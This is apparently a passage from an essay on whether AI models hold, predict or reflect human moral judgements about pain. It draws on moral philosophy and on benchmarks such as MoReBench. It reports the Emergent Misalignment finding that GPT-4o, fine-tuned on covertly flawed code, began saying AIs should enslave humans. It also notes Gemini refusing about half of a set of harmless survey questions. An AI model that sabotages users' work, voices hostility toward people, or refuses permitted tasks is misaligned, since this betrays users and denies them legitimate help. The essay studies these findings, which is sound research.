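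Alex's past systematically changed the probabilities that the models gave to the three options, and the size of the effect depended on how good or bad the past action was. La Cava and Tagarelli also found a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponded to good past conduct. Adding or subtracting this direction made the morally best choice more or less likely, and had a larger effect than changing the story. Alex faced the same decision each time, so a judgement about the decision alone could not explain the differences. But the models were playing a character, and it is reasonable to predict that a man who has stolen before is more likely to keep the money. The experiment would be more direct evidence about the models' own motives if they made the decision as themselves.

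### Emergent misalignment

One test based on Smith's argument for internalism is to change a model's judgement and see whether its conduct follows. Betley and colleagues did roughly the reverse in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, which had already been through ordinary post-training, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. None of the examples expressed a view about morality.

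The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the training examples showed the assistant writing the same kind of flawed code, but for users who had requested it for a computer security class. Training on these examples had almost no such effect. So the flawed code alone was not enough to change the model's answers. The change apparently depended on the assistant seeming to deceive someone.

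The result suggests that a model's conduct and its stated values are connected, since training that changed one also changed the other. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text what sort of character secretly sabotages people's work, and began to play that character in other conversations. Good conduct might spread to other situations in the same way, which is encouraging. But a few thousand examples on a narrow subject can also turn a model against values it used to express. The model could presumably still predict what most people would say about enslaving humans, in which case it knew how people judge but no longer judged the same way.

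The experiment does not show whether the connection also works in the other direction, from judgement to choices. Developers could test this by training a model on essays that condemn leaving animals in traps, with no examples of decisions, and then having it schedule trap checks for the pest-control company. If it paid for more sensors than before, its new judgement would have affected its choices. If it wrote more eloquently about trapped foxes but made the same choices as before, it would resemble the amoral professor.

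### Giving up points to avoid pain

An older experiment did test whether models would give up points in a game to avoid pain, though the pain was supposed to be their own. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, told models to score as many points as possible, then said that the highest-scoring option would cause the model pain and varied the pain's intensity. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the points when the pain was mild but mostly gave them up once it passed a certain intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however slight it was.

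These models have long since been replaced, but varying the intensity of the pain is the right way to find out how much weight a model gives it. The experiment could not show concern for others because nobody else was at risk, and an agent that cares only about itself would also give up points to avoid its own pain. It also does not show that the models felt anything, since the pain existed only in the instructions, and a model could have learned from human stories that people give up prizes to avoid agony.

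The same game could test for concern about others with one change to the rules. The option with the most points would now hurt a stranger or a fox, and researchers would not tell the model whether this mattered. They could compare how many points the model gave up to spare the fox with how many it gave up to spare itself. They could then check whether it behaved the same way when the fox appeared in an ordinary scheduling task instead of a game.

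## What reflective human judgement is

A model that gave up points in a game to spare a fox would be acting on a judgement that most people already hold. On other questions about pain, a model may be wrong to match what most people think now. Many free Americans in 1800 treated slavery as a normal institution. The output of Talkie, the model trained on text from before about 1930, described hitting a child who misbehaves as justifiable. A model that adopted the prevailing view of either period would have repeated that period's mistakes.

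Our period is unlikely to be an exception. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that later generations might regard caging chimpanzees, or even sending children to school, as a crime. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) warn that an AI following the majority's preferences could perpetuate biases and help people exploit minorities.

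But later opinions are not always better. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people. If we think they were mistaken about this, and not just earlier than us, we need an account of which changes of mind correct errors. Three influential accounts are reflective equilibrium, the judgement of an ideal observer or better-informed self, and coherent extrapolated volition.

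### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium began in logic. Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that we justify a rule of inference by checking that it yields inferences we accept, and justify an inference by checking that it follows a rule we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his version and its later development.

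Rawls starts from considered judgements, which a person makes when she is well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer. A trapper's opinion of his own traps, for example, fails the last condition. Rawls also excludes hesitant judgements. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to exclude a judgement before reflection starts.

Suppose someone judges that an hour in a trap matters much more for a dog than for a rat. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that fit her initial judgements, and changes only a few that don't fit. One such principle might be "Pain matters more in animals that people keep as companions." *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares this to writing a grammar that describes what a speaker already knows how to say. The principle organises her judgements but hardly tests them.

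In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from biology, psychology and other subjects. She may learn how similar the pain nerves of dogs and rats are, or meet somebody who keeps rats as pets. She can then revise the principle, the judgement or both. Rawls allows that her whole outlook may change, and he doubts that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument.

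Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added a safeguard against circular reasoning. Suppose she defends her principle with the theory that rats feel less than dogs, but believes the theory only because a rat's pain seems to her to matter less. The theory then adds no support beyond what the original judgement already gave the principle. Daniels therefore requires that background theories have some independent support.

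### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

Other philosophers describe a better judge instead of a method. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, including what the people and animals affected by the act feel. He has no stake in the outcome and no special feelings for particular people, and he is consistent. In other respects he is a normal human being.

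On Peter Railton's account, from the 1980s, what is good for a particular person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids.

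Michael Smith holds that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual situation, which may differ from what that self would do. Suppose a woman loses a game of squash and is so angry that she might hit her opponent if she went near him. Her fully rational self would not be angry and could safely shake his hand, but would want her to walk away. Smith also expects fully rational people to come to want the same things for anyone in a given situation. Railton's account of a person's good does not require this agreement.

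Reflective equilibrium is usually used to find out which moral beliefs a person is justified in holding, and it leaves open what would make those beliefs true. Firth, Railton and Smith use a better-placed judge to define, respectively, what is wrong, what is good for someone, and what someone has reason to do. An objection to the choice of judge is therefore more serious for their accounts than for reflective equilibrium.

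### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky was trying to work out what to tell a superintelligent AI to do. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to humanity. The AI would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The phrase about the people we wish we were addresses conflicts within a person. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition does not include the murder.

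He names three things that can go wrong in the extrapolation. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable, "muddle" that it contradicts itself, and "distance" that the present person would find the result hard to understand or accept. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could block a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

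Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky considered the rules about agreement optional. He wanted the extrapolation to be a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the idea that the AI acts only as far as most people's extrapolated wishes agree.

These accounts can treat the same man quite differently. For example, a trapper may believe that foxes feel very little. In wide reflective equilibrium, he examines that belief along with his principles and may change his mind about his traps. Firth's ideal observer judges the traps without consulting him. Railton's better-informed version of the trapper knows exactly what the fox feels but advises only on what would be good for the trapper, so he might recommend a trap that earns more money. Coherent extrapolated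 volition includes what the trapper would want if he had learned more, along with what everyone else would want if they had.

### An hour of agony and any number of headaches

A person's judgements about pain can conflict even if she has all the facts. These three claims attract many people:

1. One person's hour of agony is worse than any number of people having a mild headache for an hour.
2. Any pain is less bad than a slightly milder pain suffered by ten times as many people.
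3. "Worse than" is transitive: if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

We can give the agony an intensity of 100 and the mild headache an intensity of 1, and assume that every pain lasts an hour. We start with one person at 100. By claim 2, ten people at 99 would be worse, and a hundred people at 98 would be worse again. After 99 such steps we reach 10⁹⁹ people at intensity 1. Since every step makes things worse, claim 3 implies that the headaches are worse than the agony. Claim 1 implies the opposite, so at least one of the claims is false.

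Arguments of this kind come from Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, who mostly use pains within a single life. Erik Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a series from Rachels that begins with one year of excruciating agony and ends with 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks his audiences whether they would choose a pain or a slightly milder one that lasted two, three or five times as long. He also asks whether a very long life would be better with two years of torture or with one extra mosquito bite a month. He estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter pain, and that over 95% prefer the extra bites. These figures are his impressions from lectures rather than survey results, but they suggest that the conflict is common.

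Someone might object that nobody can form a sensible judgement about 10⁹⁹ people, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. We can avoid such numbers by taking bigger steps. If each step halves the pain, seven steps bring it below 1, with only ten million sufferers. But half the pain is no longer "slightly milder", so claim 2 becomes easier to doubt.

### Two ways to be consistent

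Ines and Joel are both careful, well informed and troubled by the conflict. Ines gives up claim 1. Imagining a million headaches feels much the same to her as imagining a billion, so she distrusts her sense that no number could be enough. She also thinks it is reasonable to let a great many people drive to a concert for a pleasant evening, although a few will burn in crashes.

Ines cubes each intensity before adding, because simply adding intensities would make 101 mild headaches worse than an hour of agony, which she finds absurd. The agony now counts for as much as 100³, or a million, mild headaches, and every step down the series still makes things worse. The comparison is closest at the last step, from intensity 2 to 1, where each person at 2 counts for 2³ = 8 and the ten people who replace him count for 10 × 1³ = 10.

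Joel gives up claim 2. He thinks severe pain takes over a person's mind and a headache doesn't, and he puts the boundary at 60. When he compares two outcomes, he first counts the people at 60 or above, and considers milder pains only if those numbers are equal. His rule is consistent with claim 2 at 98 of the 99 steps and conflicts with it at the step from 60 to 59. Simon Knutsson lists several philosophers who have defended views like this, on which some pains are worse than any amount of milder ones, and he finds such a view plausible for the worst torture.

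Both positions have implications that are hard to accept. If a health service could either spare one patient an hour of agony or spare ten million people a mild headache, Ines would have it treat the headaches. Joel would have it treat the patient, but he must also say that one person's pain at 60 is worse than a whole planet's at 59, although hardly anyone could tell the two pains apart. If he says instead that the boundary is vague and lies somewhere between 50 and 70, he must hold that one of the steps is false without being able to say which.

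Someone who gave up transitivity could keep the other two claims, but she might then be unable to choose, because whichever of the hundred outcomes in the series she picked, another would be better. Ordinary decisions also depend on transitivity. Temkin gives the example of choosing among seven cars by comparing two at a time and rejecting the loser. This method makes no sense if a rejected car might be better than a car that beats the one it lost to.

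Temkin used to argue that "better than" is not transitive. He now thinks he must give up one of several beliefs he values, but cannot decide which. Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that the beliefs conflict, but is not inclined to give up transitivity for most of Temkin's examples. So philosophers who have spent years on this problem and know the same arguments still disagree.

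### Starting points and end points

Ines and Joel might have disagreed because they heard the claims in a different order. If Ines went through the series first, she may have accepted each step before seeing where they led. If Joel was first asked to compare the agony with the headaches, he already had a firm conviction and so a motive to look for a faulty step. Expertise may not prevent this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor familiarity with the topic reduced the effect.

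A defender of wide reflective equilibrium can include that finding in the reflection. Some months later, Ines and Joel could each go through the argument in the other order and put less trust in any answer that changed. This would reduce the effect of order but might not lead them to agree, since Joel may be surer of claim 1 and Ines of claim 2 regardless of order.

They could still learn from each other. Joel might point out that Ines can be 99% confident in each step and yet doubt the conclusion. If her doubts about the steps are independent, the probability that all 99 are correct is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. Ines might reply that her doubts are not independent, because the steps are so alike that if the first 50 are correct, the 51st almost certainly is too. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends that when two people reach different equilibria, each should look for the point where they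 diverged and ask whether the other made the better decision there.

Even after this, both may keep their views. Rawls accepted that reflection might not lead everyone to the same conclusions, or even one person to the same conclusions each time. Scanlon thinks two conflicting views could be equally justified, and considers this a form of pluralism, not relativism. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* goes further and cautions against hoping that people's values will converge at all.

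Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, because the AI would leave a question open where people's extrapolated wishes did not agree. That works well when waiting does no harm. But the health service has one budget, and if it waits for Ines and Joel to agree, both the patient and the people with headaches stay in pain.

### Whether reflection only tidies prejudice

A person can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think the moral beliefs we start with deserve our confidence. If they don't, making them fit together may only produce a coherent set of errors. Someone in the crowd that burned cats in Paris could have coherently believed that animals exist for our use, that their pain counts for nothing, and that a bonfire which amuses people is therefore a good thing.

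Peter Singer suggests how such errors might arise. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks that pushing disturbs us because our ancestors evolved in a world where people killed each other at close range, and that how long people have been able to kill in a particular way has no moral importance. Claim 1 may similarly owe some of its appeal to the limits of our imagination, since we can easily picture one person in agony but not a billion headaches.

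The usual reply is that these objections are much stronger against narrow reflective equilibrium than against the wide kind. A member of the crowd who reflected widely would have to consider what cats feel, why he treats their pain differently from a dog's, and whether he would accept the principle if a stronger creature applied it to him. He could also take Singer's argument into account and trust his feelings about the footbridge less. Cecchini and colleagues would have researchers start earlier, by using controlled experiments to collect people's intuitions and filter out some of the biased ones.

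Singer finds this reply too easy. He says that if the method can absorb any criticism, it is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but argues that the method still forbids anyone to declare one class of judgements justified in advance, or to refuse to consider another. That seems right, but considering every judgement fairly doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Someone certain enough that cats don't matter could consider all the opposing judgements and not change his mind.

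### Trusting a better-informed self

Accounts that rely on an idealised judge face a different problem, which is how to choose the judge. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that it cannot explain to the ordinary Carlsmith, and says that it would be a terrible mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead. It is unclear whether the being has discovered something precious or become alien.

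On the view Carlsmith examines, a person's idealised attitudes are what make things valuable for her, so we cannot check the galaxy-sized mind against any independent truth. We could let the present person choose how to idealise herself, but she may be undecided or choose badly. Her idealised self could choose instead, but we would need to know which idealised self to ask. More information doesn't fully solve the problem, because Ines and Joel could know exactly how every headache felt and still disagree about how to weigh the headaches against the agony.

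Carlsmith concludes that we cannot simply defer to the people we would become through reflection, and must decide for ourselves how much authority to give them. But he allows that very different ways of idealising a person might agree on a good deal. This is probably the best reply available, because if a judgement stays the same whether someone reads the philosophers or the biologists first, and whether she reflects alone or in company, the choice of procedure matters less for that judgement.

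### Which judgements about pain are likely to survive

By that standard, the judgement that pointless intense pain is bad for the one who suffers it is very likely to survive. People hold it when they are calm and have nothing to gain, and it does not depend on a factual belief that research might overturn. Ines and Joel disagree about the headaches, but neither doubts that the agony is bad. They could have resolved their conflict by deciding that pain is never bad, since no outcome in the series would then be worse than another. Almost nobody considers this option, which suggests that people hold the judgement firmly.

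The claim that such pain is bad whoever has it is somewhat less secure. Learning why we neglect strangers would probably strengthen it for most people, because distance and unfamiliarity look like poor reasons for neglect once someone states them openly. But this prediction doesn't cover every possible reasoner, since a consistent egoist could reflect for years and remain an egoist, and Nagel's argument against egoism has a gap.

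Judgements about what justifies pain are much more open to revision, often for factual reasons. A father who canes his son because he believes it will make him a better man already thinks that pain needs a purpose. If he learned that caning does not improve children, he could condemn it without changing his principles. Many past moral changes may have happened this way, with people keeping the same judgement about pointless pain but applying it to more cases as they stopped believing that the pain served a purpose.

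Facts have less influence on the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Someone who comes to think that nobody is ultimately responsible for his own character may abandon this belief, but others have studied the same arguments about free will and still think that a murderer's pain is fitting. As with the headaches, careful people may reach different conclusions.

Many people give less weight to a rat's pain than to a dog's. This difference seems likely to shrink with reflection, since much of it comes from familiarity and doubtful beliefs about what rats feel. It may not disappear, because an owner can think she owes her own dog special care without believing that its pain is worse.

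Reflection could also extend the judgement to cases that people rarely think about. If a fox's hour under a fallen branch is as bad as its hour in a trap, then the pain of animals that starve, freeze or die of parasites in the wild is also as bad as equal pain caused by people. Some people will conclude that we should try to reduce such pain when we can do so safely. Others will decide that we have good reasons to leave wild animals alone, and some may begin to doubt the original judgement.

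## Whether future models could mirror reflective judgement

Few people ever work through the argument about agony and headaches, or ask what follows from the pain of wild animals. Careful reflection can take years, and most people have other things to do. A capable model might do some of that work for them and report what they would have concluded. The argument that this is possible goes roughly like this:

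1. Models can predict the moral judgements that people make now.
2. Human writing also records how people revise their judgements when they learn facts or hear objections.
3. A more capable model that had learned how people revise their judgements could continue the process further than people have taken it.
4. So a future model could report what people would conclude on reflection.

This conclusion is only about prediction, the weakest of the four senses of inheriting a moral judgement. A model could predict the judgement we would reach on reflection and still give a different one as its own, or act on neither. But the prediction alone would be useful. For example, before building sheds for her hens, a farmer could ask whether she would come to regret keeping them that way.

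### Predictions about familiar and strange cases

Models closely match people's average ratings when the cases are ordinary, such as someone yelling at a waiter. The blogger dynomight asked eight leading models of the time about twelve less ordinary puzzles. For each one, the models predicted what percentage of current Western adults would agree with a moral claim. More than 1,500 readers made the same predictions and also gave their own opinions.

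Four of the puzzles are familiar. In one, egg producers kill seven billion male chicks a year, usually by grinding or suffocation, and the question is whether the law should require a new technology that could prevent this for an extra two cents an egg. Four others are stranger, such as one in which an AI has three seconds to decide whether to release a virus that would make everyone 10% happier but obsessed with Jaffa cakes. The last four are stranger still, and one involves a 0.0012% chance that a kind of subatomic particle is conscious.

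The models' predictions were similar to the readers' average predictions, although Gemini refused to answer about half the questions. The answers varied more for the stranger puzzles. But nobody polled the public, so the models and the readers could have made the same mistakes. The readers were also unusual. About 12% personally thought that a woman should kill her dying grandmother to give the inheritance to charity, compared with 11% who opposed the rule about eggs.

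The puzzles also measured only what people think now. If 60% of adults support the rule about chicks today, the figure after a month of reading about hatcheries could be 90%, or it could still be 60%.

### What writing records about changes of mind

Human writing includes many examples of people changing their minds. Former hunters write memoirs about giving up hunting, judges overrule their own earlier decisions, and people on internet forums admit after many replies that they treated a sister badly. Temkin defended one view of "better than" in print and later wrote that he could no longer decide. To predict how such a text continues, a model has to learn something about which objections change people's minds.

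The written record is selective, though. Someone who gives up meat may write a book about it, while someone who considers it for a month and keeps eating meat probably won't. Suppose 100 people reflect seriously and 30 of them change their minds. If half of those 30 write about it, and only a tenth of the other 70 do, the record will contain 15 people who changed their minds and seven who didn't. A model that treated the record as representative would estimate that reflection changes 68% of minds, when the true figure is 30%.

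People also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with reflection. A man may drop his objection to fur because his new employer sells it, and sincerely describe the change as a sign of maturity. To mirror reflective judgement, a model must distinguish corrections from other changes of mind, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. Better data would help. Researchers could ask people what they think about a question, give them the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, and ask them again some months later, keeping the answers of those whose views stayed the same.

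### Whether models reason well enough to go further

A model that continued human reflection would have to notice what matters in a case, weigh it, and respond sensibly to objections. *MoReBench* (2025) tried to score this kind of reasoning, not only verdicts. For the benchmark, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things an answer should avoid.

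Suppose a dilemma had three weighted criteria: noting that a patient is in pain (3), noting that her brother objects to the treatment (2), and recommending something illegal (−3). An answer that noted the pain, omitted the brother's objection and recommended nothing illegal would earn 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%.

The researchers applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These averages come from the results for each model; the paper's text gives lower ones, including 41.5% for weighing.) The scores barely correlated with the same models' results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so more capable models may not automatically reflect better.

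Human experts did not score perfectly either. For 30 of the dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote careful answers that argued for opposite conclusions. The two sets of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The closeness of these scores is reassuring because it suggests that the criteria reward good reasoning whichever side it supports. The scores also show that a skilled person can leave out much of what another expert considers important.

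Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark underestimates models. They asked models to write criteria for each dilemma, as the experts had. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89.0% of the content of the experts' criteria, by weight, while its ordinary answers covered only 70.9%. Even a very small Llama model's criteria covered 81.2%. So models seem able to identify many considerations that they leave out of their ordinary answers.

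Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they had those criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. But GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved it, and a third model marked the answers. More general criteria are also easier to satisfy. Gemma 3 4B, a tiny model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria for good features, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4. Zhu and Lazar take results like this as a sign that small models have the relevant moral knowledge, but such results could equally mean that the revised test no longer separates good from mediocre reasoning.

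The models also wrote criteria that the experts had not thought of, more than twice as many as the experts wrote that the models had missed. Nearly half of the models' unique criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as giving a balanced account of the dilemma. On consequences, harm and benefit, the experts contributed slightly more criteria of their own (917) than the models did (878). To go further than people have, a model would presumably need to find new reasons, not just set out known ones more carefully.

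Other parts of reflection have received less attention. Only three of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) notes that researchers who collect justifications rarely test whether the reasoning supports the decision. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that alignment training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". Some of the models it examined gave sophisticated justifications for choices that belonged to a much less mature stage of moral reasoning.

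In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether freely available models could act as artificial moral assistants, systems that help a person think through a moral decision. They expect an assistant to turn an abstract value, such as loyalty, into advice for a particular situation, and then to check the consequences of each option against that advice. The models varied considerably and were weakest at abductive reasoning, which looks for the best explanation. A person seeking reflective equilibrium needs such reasoning to find principles that fit her judgements.

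A small informal experiment tested how models respond to objections. Three models answered ten classic dilemmas three times each, then answered again after reading a strong argument for the other side. In one dilemma, an envoy must decide whether to trick an abandoned soldier out of his bow to end a war. Llama 3.1 70B approved of the trick every time, then rejected it every time after reading that it would repeat the original injustice to the soldier. Mistral Large did not change any of its answers. It is hard to say which model behaved better, because the results don't distinguish persuasion from agreeableness, or principle from stubbornness. Adding bad arguments that sound equally confident would make the experiment more informative, since a model that reflects well would change its answers in response to good arguments but not bad ones.

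### Advice that readers like

The most widely reported evidence that models reason well about ethics comes from people's ratings of the models' advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

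Readers might prefer advice because it is right, or because it is clear, warm or close to what they already believed. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises this kind of objection to a study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in which 299 Americans rated moral explanations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. The reply points out that the human explanations came from university undergraduates and that the study used only ten pairs. Appiah is a much stronger comparison than an undergraduate, but the worry about style applies to his column too. Maximilian Maier, who worked on the study of omission bias in models, told PsyPost that people's preference for a model's advice does not mean the advice is "actually more sound".

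The ratings also record what people think of advice when they first read it, and reflection might change their minds. A reader who eats bacon may rate advice as thoughtful because she is pleased to hear that her guilt about pigs is excessive. Researchers could ask the same raters again after showing them the strongest objection to each piece of advice. If the raters still preferred GPT-4o's advice, that would be better evidence that the model could anticipate reflective judgement. A model trained only on the first ratings would learn to give advice that pleases people who have not thought about the question for long.

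### Verdicts that move with context and feeling

A reflective judgement should not depend on incidental wording. Several models' verdicts do, but so do people's, and some of the changes in verdict are defensible. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then altered the stories in one of three ways: spelling out the good the killing would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the reader's own family.

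Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people found similar shifts, but people shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points), then with vivid suffering (10.5), and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3). Most models responded most to the benefits. Agreement with people on the original stories did not reliably predict whether a model would shift as people did. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the original stories, while OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral, matched them on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely for two of the three alterations. The human comparison covered just 20 stories, with perhaps 33 answers to each version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

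Some of these shifts may survive reflection better than others. A mother may decide after long thought that she owes more to her own child than to a stranger. She is less likely to decide that hostages matter more when somebody describes their screams, since she could have guessed that they were frightened. Firth's ideal observer would ignore both the description and the family tie, but a model that mirrored reflective judgement would need to keep some kinds of sensitivity to context and lose others. Neither steady answers nor a close match with the survey would show that it had done so.

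Models' response to emotional words is more clearly an error. Saim and Jiang, who added feelings to stories from Reddit, also tested claims from the justice part of ETHICS, which come in groups of four that differ by a few words. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotions to all four claims in a group, so the emotions gave no reason to rank the claims differently. But after this change, the models rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases.

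Smaller models' ratings shifted more than those of larger ones, which supports the hope that this kind of error will fade as models improve. Sauter and Schirmer found a less simple trend. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded more. The newer models also tended to follow the rules more strictly in the original stories. A model that refuses to break a rule in any circumstances will give very stable judgements, but people who reflect do not usually conclude that rules should never be broken.

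### No agreed answers to learn from

A model's prediction of what people would conclude after reflection can't be checked against the outcome, as a weather forecast can, because nobody has finished reflecting on questions such as the pain of wild animals. An early program called MedEthEx avoided this problem by copying one medical ethicist. She rated how strongly four duties applied to each case, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, and said what the doctor should do. The program then looked for a procedure that reproduced her answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* observes that MedEthEx needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

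Language models don't have that limitation, because they can assign probabilities to several answers. Developers could also reward good reasoning without deciding which conclusion is correct. This seems feasible, because the experts who argued for opposite conclusions in *MoReBench* got almost the same score. Snoswell and colleagues recommend asking whether a reasonable person could hold a given verdict, though only ten of the papers they surveyed had done so. They add that recognising good work is usually easier than producing it, which would let developers use a good judge of moral reasoning to train a better reasoner.

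The judge's standards then matter a great deal. About 83% of the experts who wrote the benchmark's criteria came from the United States, Britain and Canada. A model trained on their criteria might learn to predict what a North American philosopher would conclude after reflection, while a shepherd in Mongolia might reach a different conclusion.

### Cases unlike anything in the record

People have written a great deal about foxes in traps, but until recently nothing about the giant squid in one of dynomight's puzzles, which covers a whole planet, feels every emotion 10 trillion times more deeply than any person, and enjoys eating people. Ines decided by multiplying and adding that enough headaches could outweigh an hour of agony. By the same arithmetic, she might have to feed humanity to the squid. She would probably revise her rule before she accepted that, but it is hard to predict which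 part she would give up, and a model that had learned the rule from her views on headaches would have to guess.

Models also have trouble with new cases that are much less exotic. In research described in the MINT Lab's overview, GPT-4o outscored non-experts on four of five aspects of moral competence when the cases came from published collections. The overview argues that such results do not hold up under closer scrutiny. It cites a second experiment with newly written stories, which mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and used no loaded words to point out the relevant ones.

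One reply is that people have no settled opinion about the squid either, so there may be nothing yet for a model to get wrong. That seems fair, provided the model reports low confidence. A confident wrong prediction would be worse than none, especially if someone acted on it. Researchers could test whether a model's confidence is reliable by removing every discussion of a real subject, such as organ transplants, from its training text and then having it predict what people think about that subject. If the model reported low confidence where its predictions were poor, people could at least tell when not to rely on it.

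### People who go on disagreeing

Ines and Joel may disagree about the headaches however long they reflect. A model could mirror this accurately by predicting what share of people would end up with each view, but that prediction would not settle whom the health service should treat.

A model could instead mirror each person separately. Some philosophers have proposed moral assistants that take a user's principles and identify the action that fits them best. Galatolo and colleagues object that such an assistant could become an echo chamber, since it would help a user with bad principles to follow them. Its developers would presumably exclude a principle such as "cause as much suffering as possible", but deciding what else to exclude means taking a moral position. Galatolo and colleagues prefer an assistant that sets out the relevant considerations and reasoning, and leaves the user to decide.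 The user would then do the reflecting, and the model would not need to predict the conclusion.

Even this more modest assistant would have to reason well within moral outlooks that its training did not favour. A separate part of *MoReBench* tested how well models could reason as followers of a particular moral theory. They averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% for a theory that treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. The assistant would therefore reflect an Aristotelian's reasoning somewhat less well than a Kantian's, and the Aristotelian might not notice.

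### A model that approves of its own training

Reflection includes asking whether one's own values are good. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles, and it asked one model, Claude Mythos Preview, whether it endorsed its training. The model replied that it was judging the principles by values they had shaped, and that its endorsement was worthless if a model would endorse any principles it was trained on.

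The strength of this objection depends on how often models endorse bad principles. Suppose we are 50% sure that a model was trained on good principles. Suppose also that models endorse the principles they were trained on 95% of the time if those are good and 90% of the time if they are bad. The model's endorsement should raise our confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If models endorsed bad principles just 30% of the time, it should raise our confidence to 76%.

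Estimating the true figures would take an experiment. A company could train several copies of a model on different principles, including a set which holds that pain does not matter in animals that nobody owns. Each copy would then read the best objections to its own principles and say whether it still accepted them. If the copy with the bad rule rejected it, a model's approval of its principles would be some evidence for them. If every copy defended what it had learned, Claude's reply would be right.

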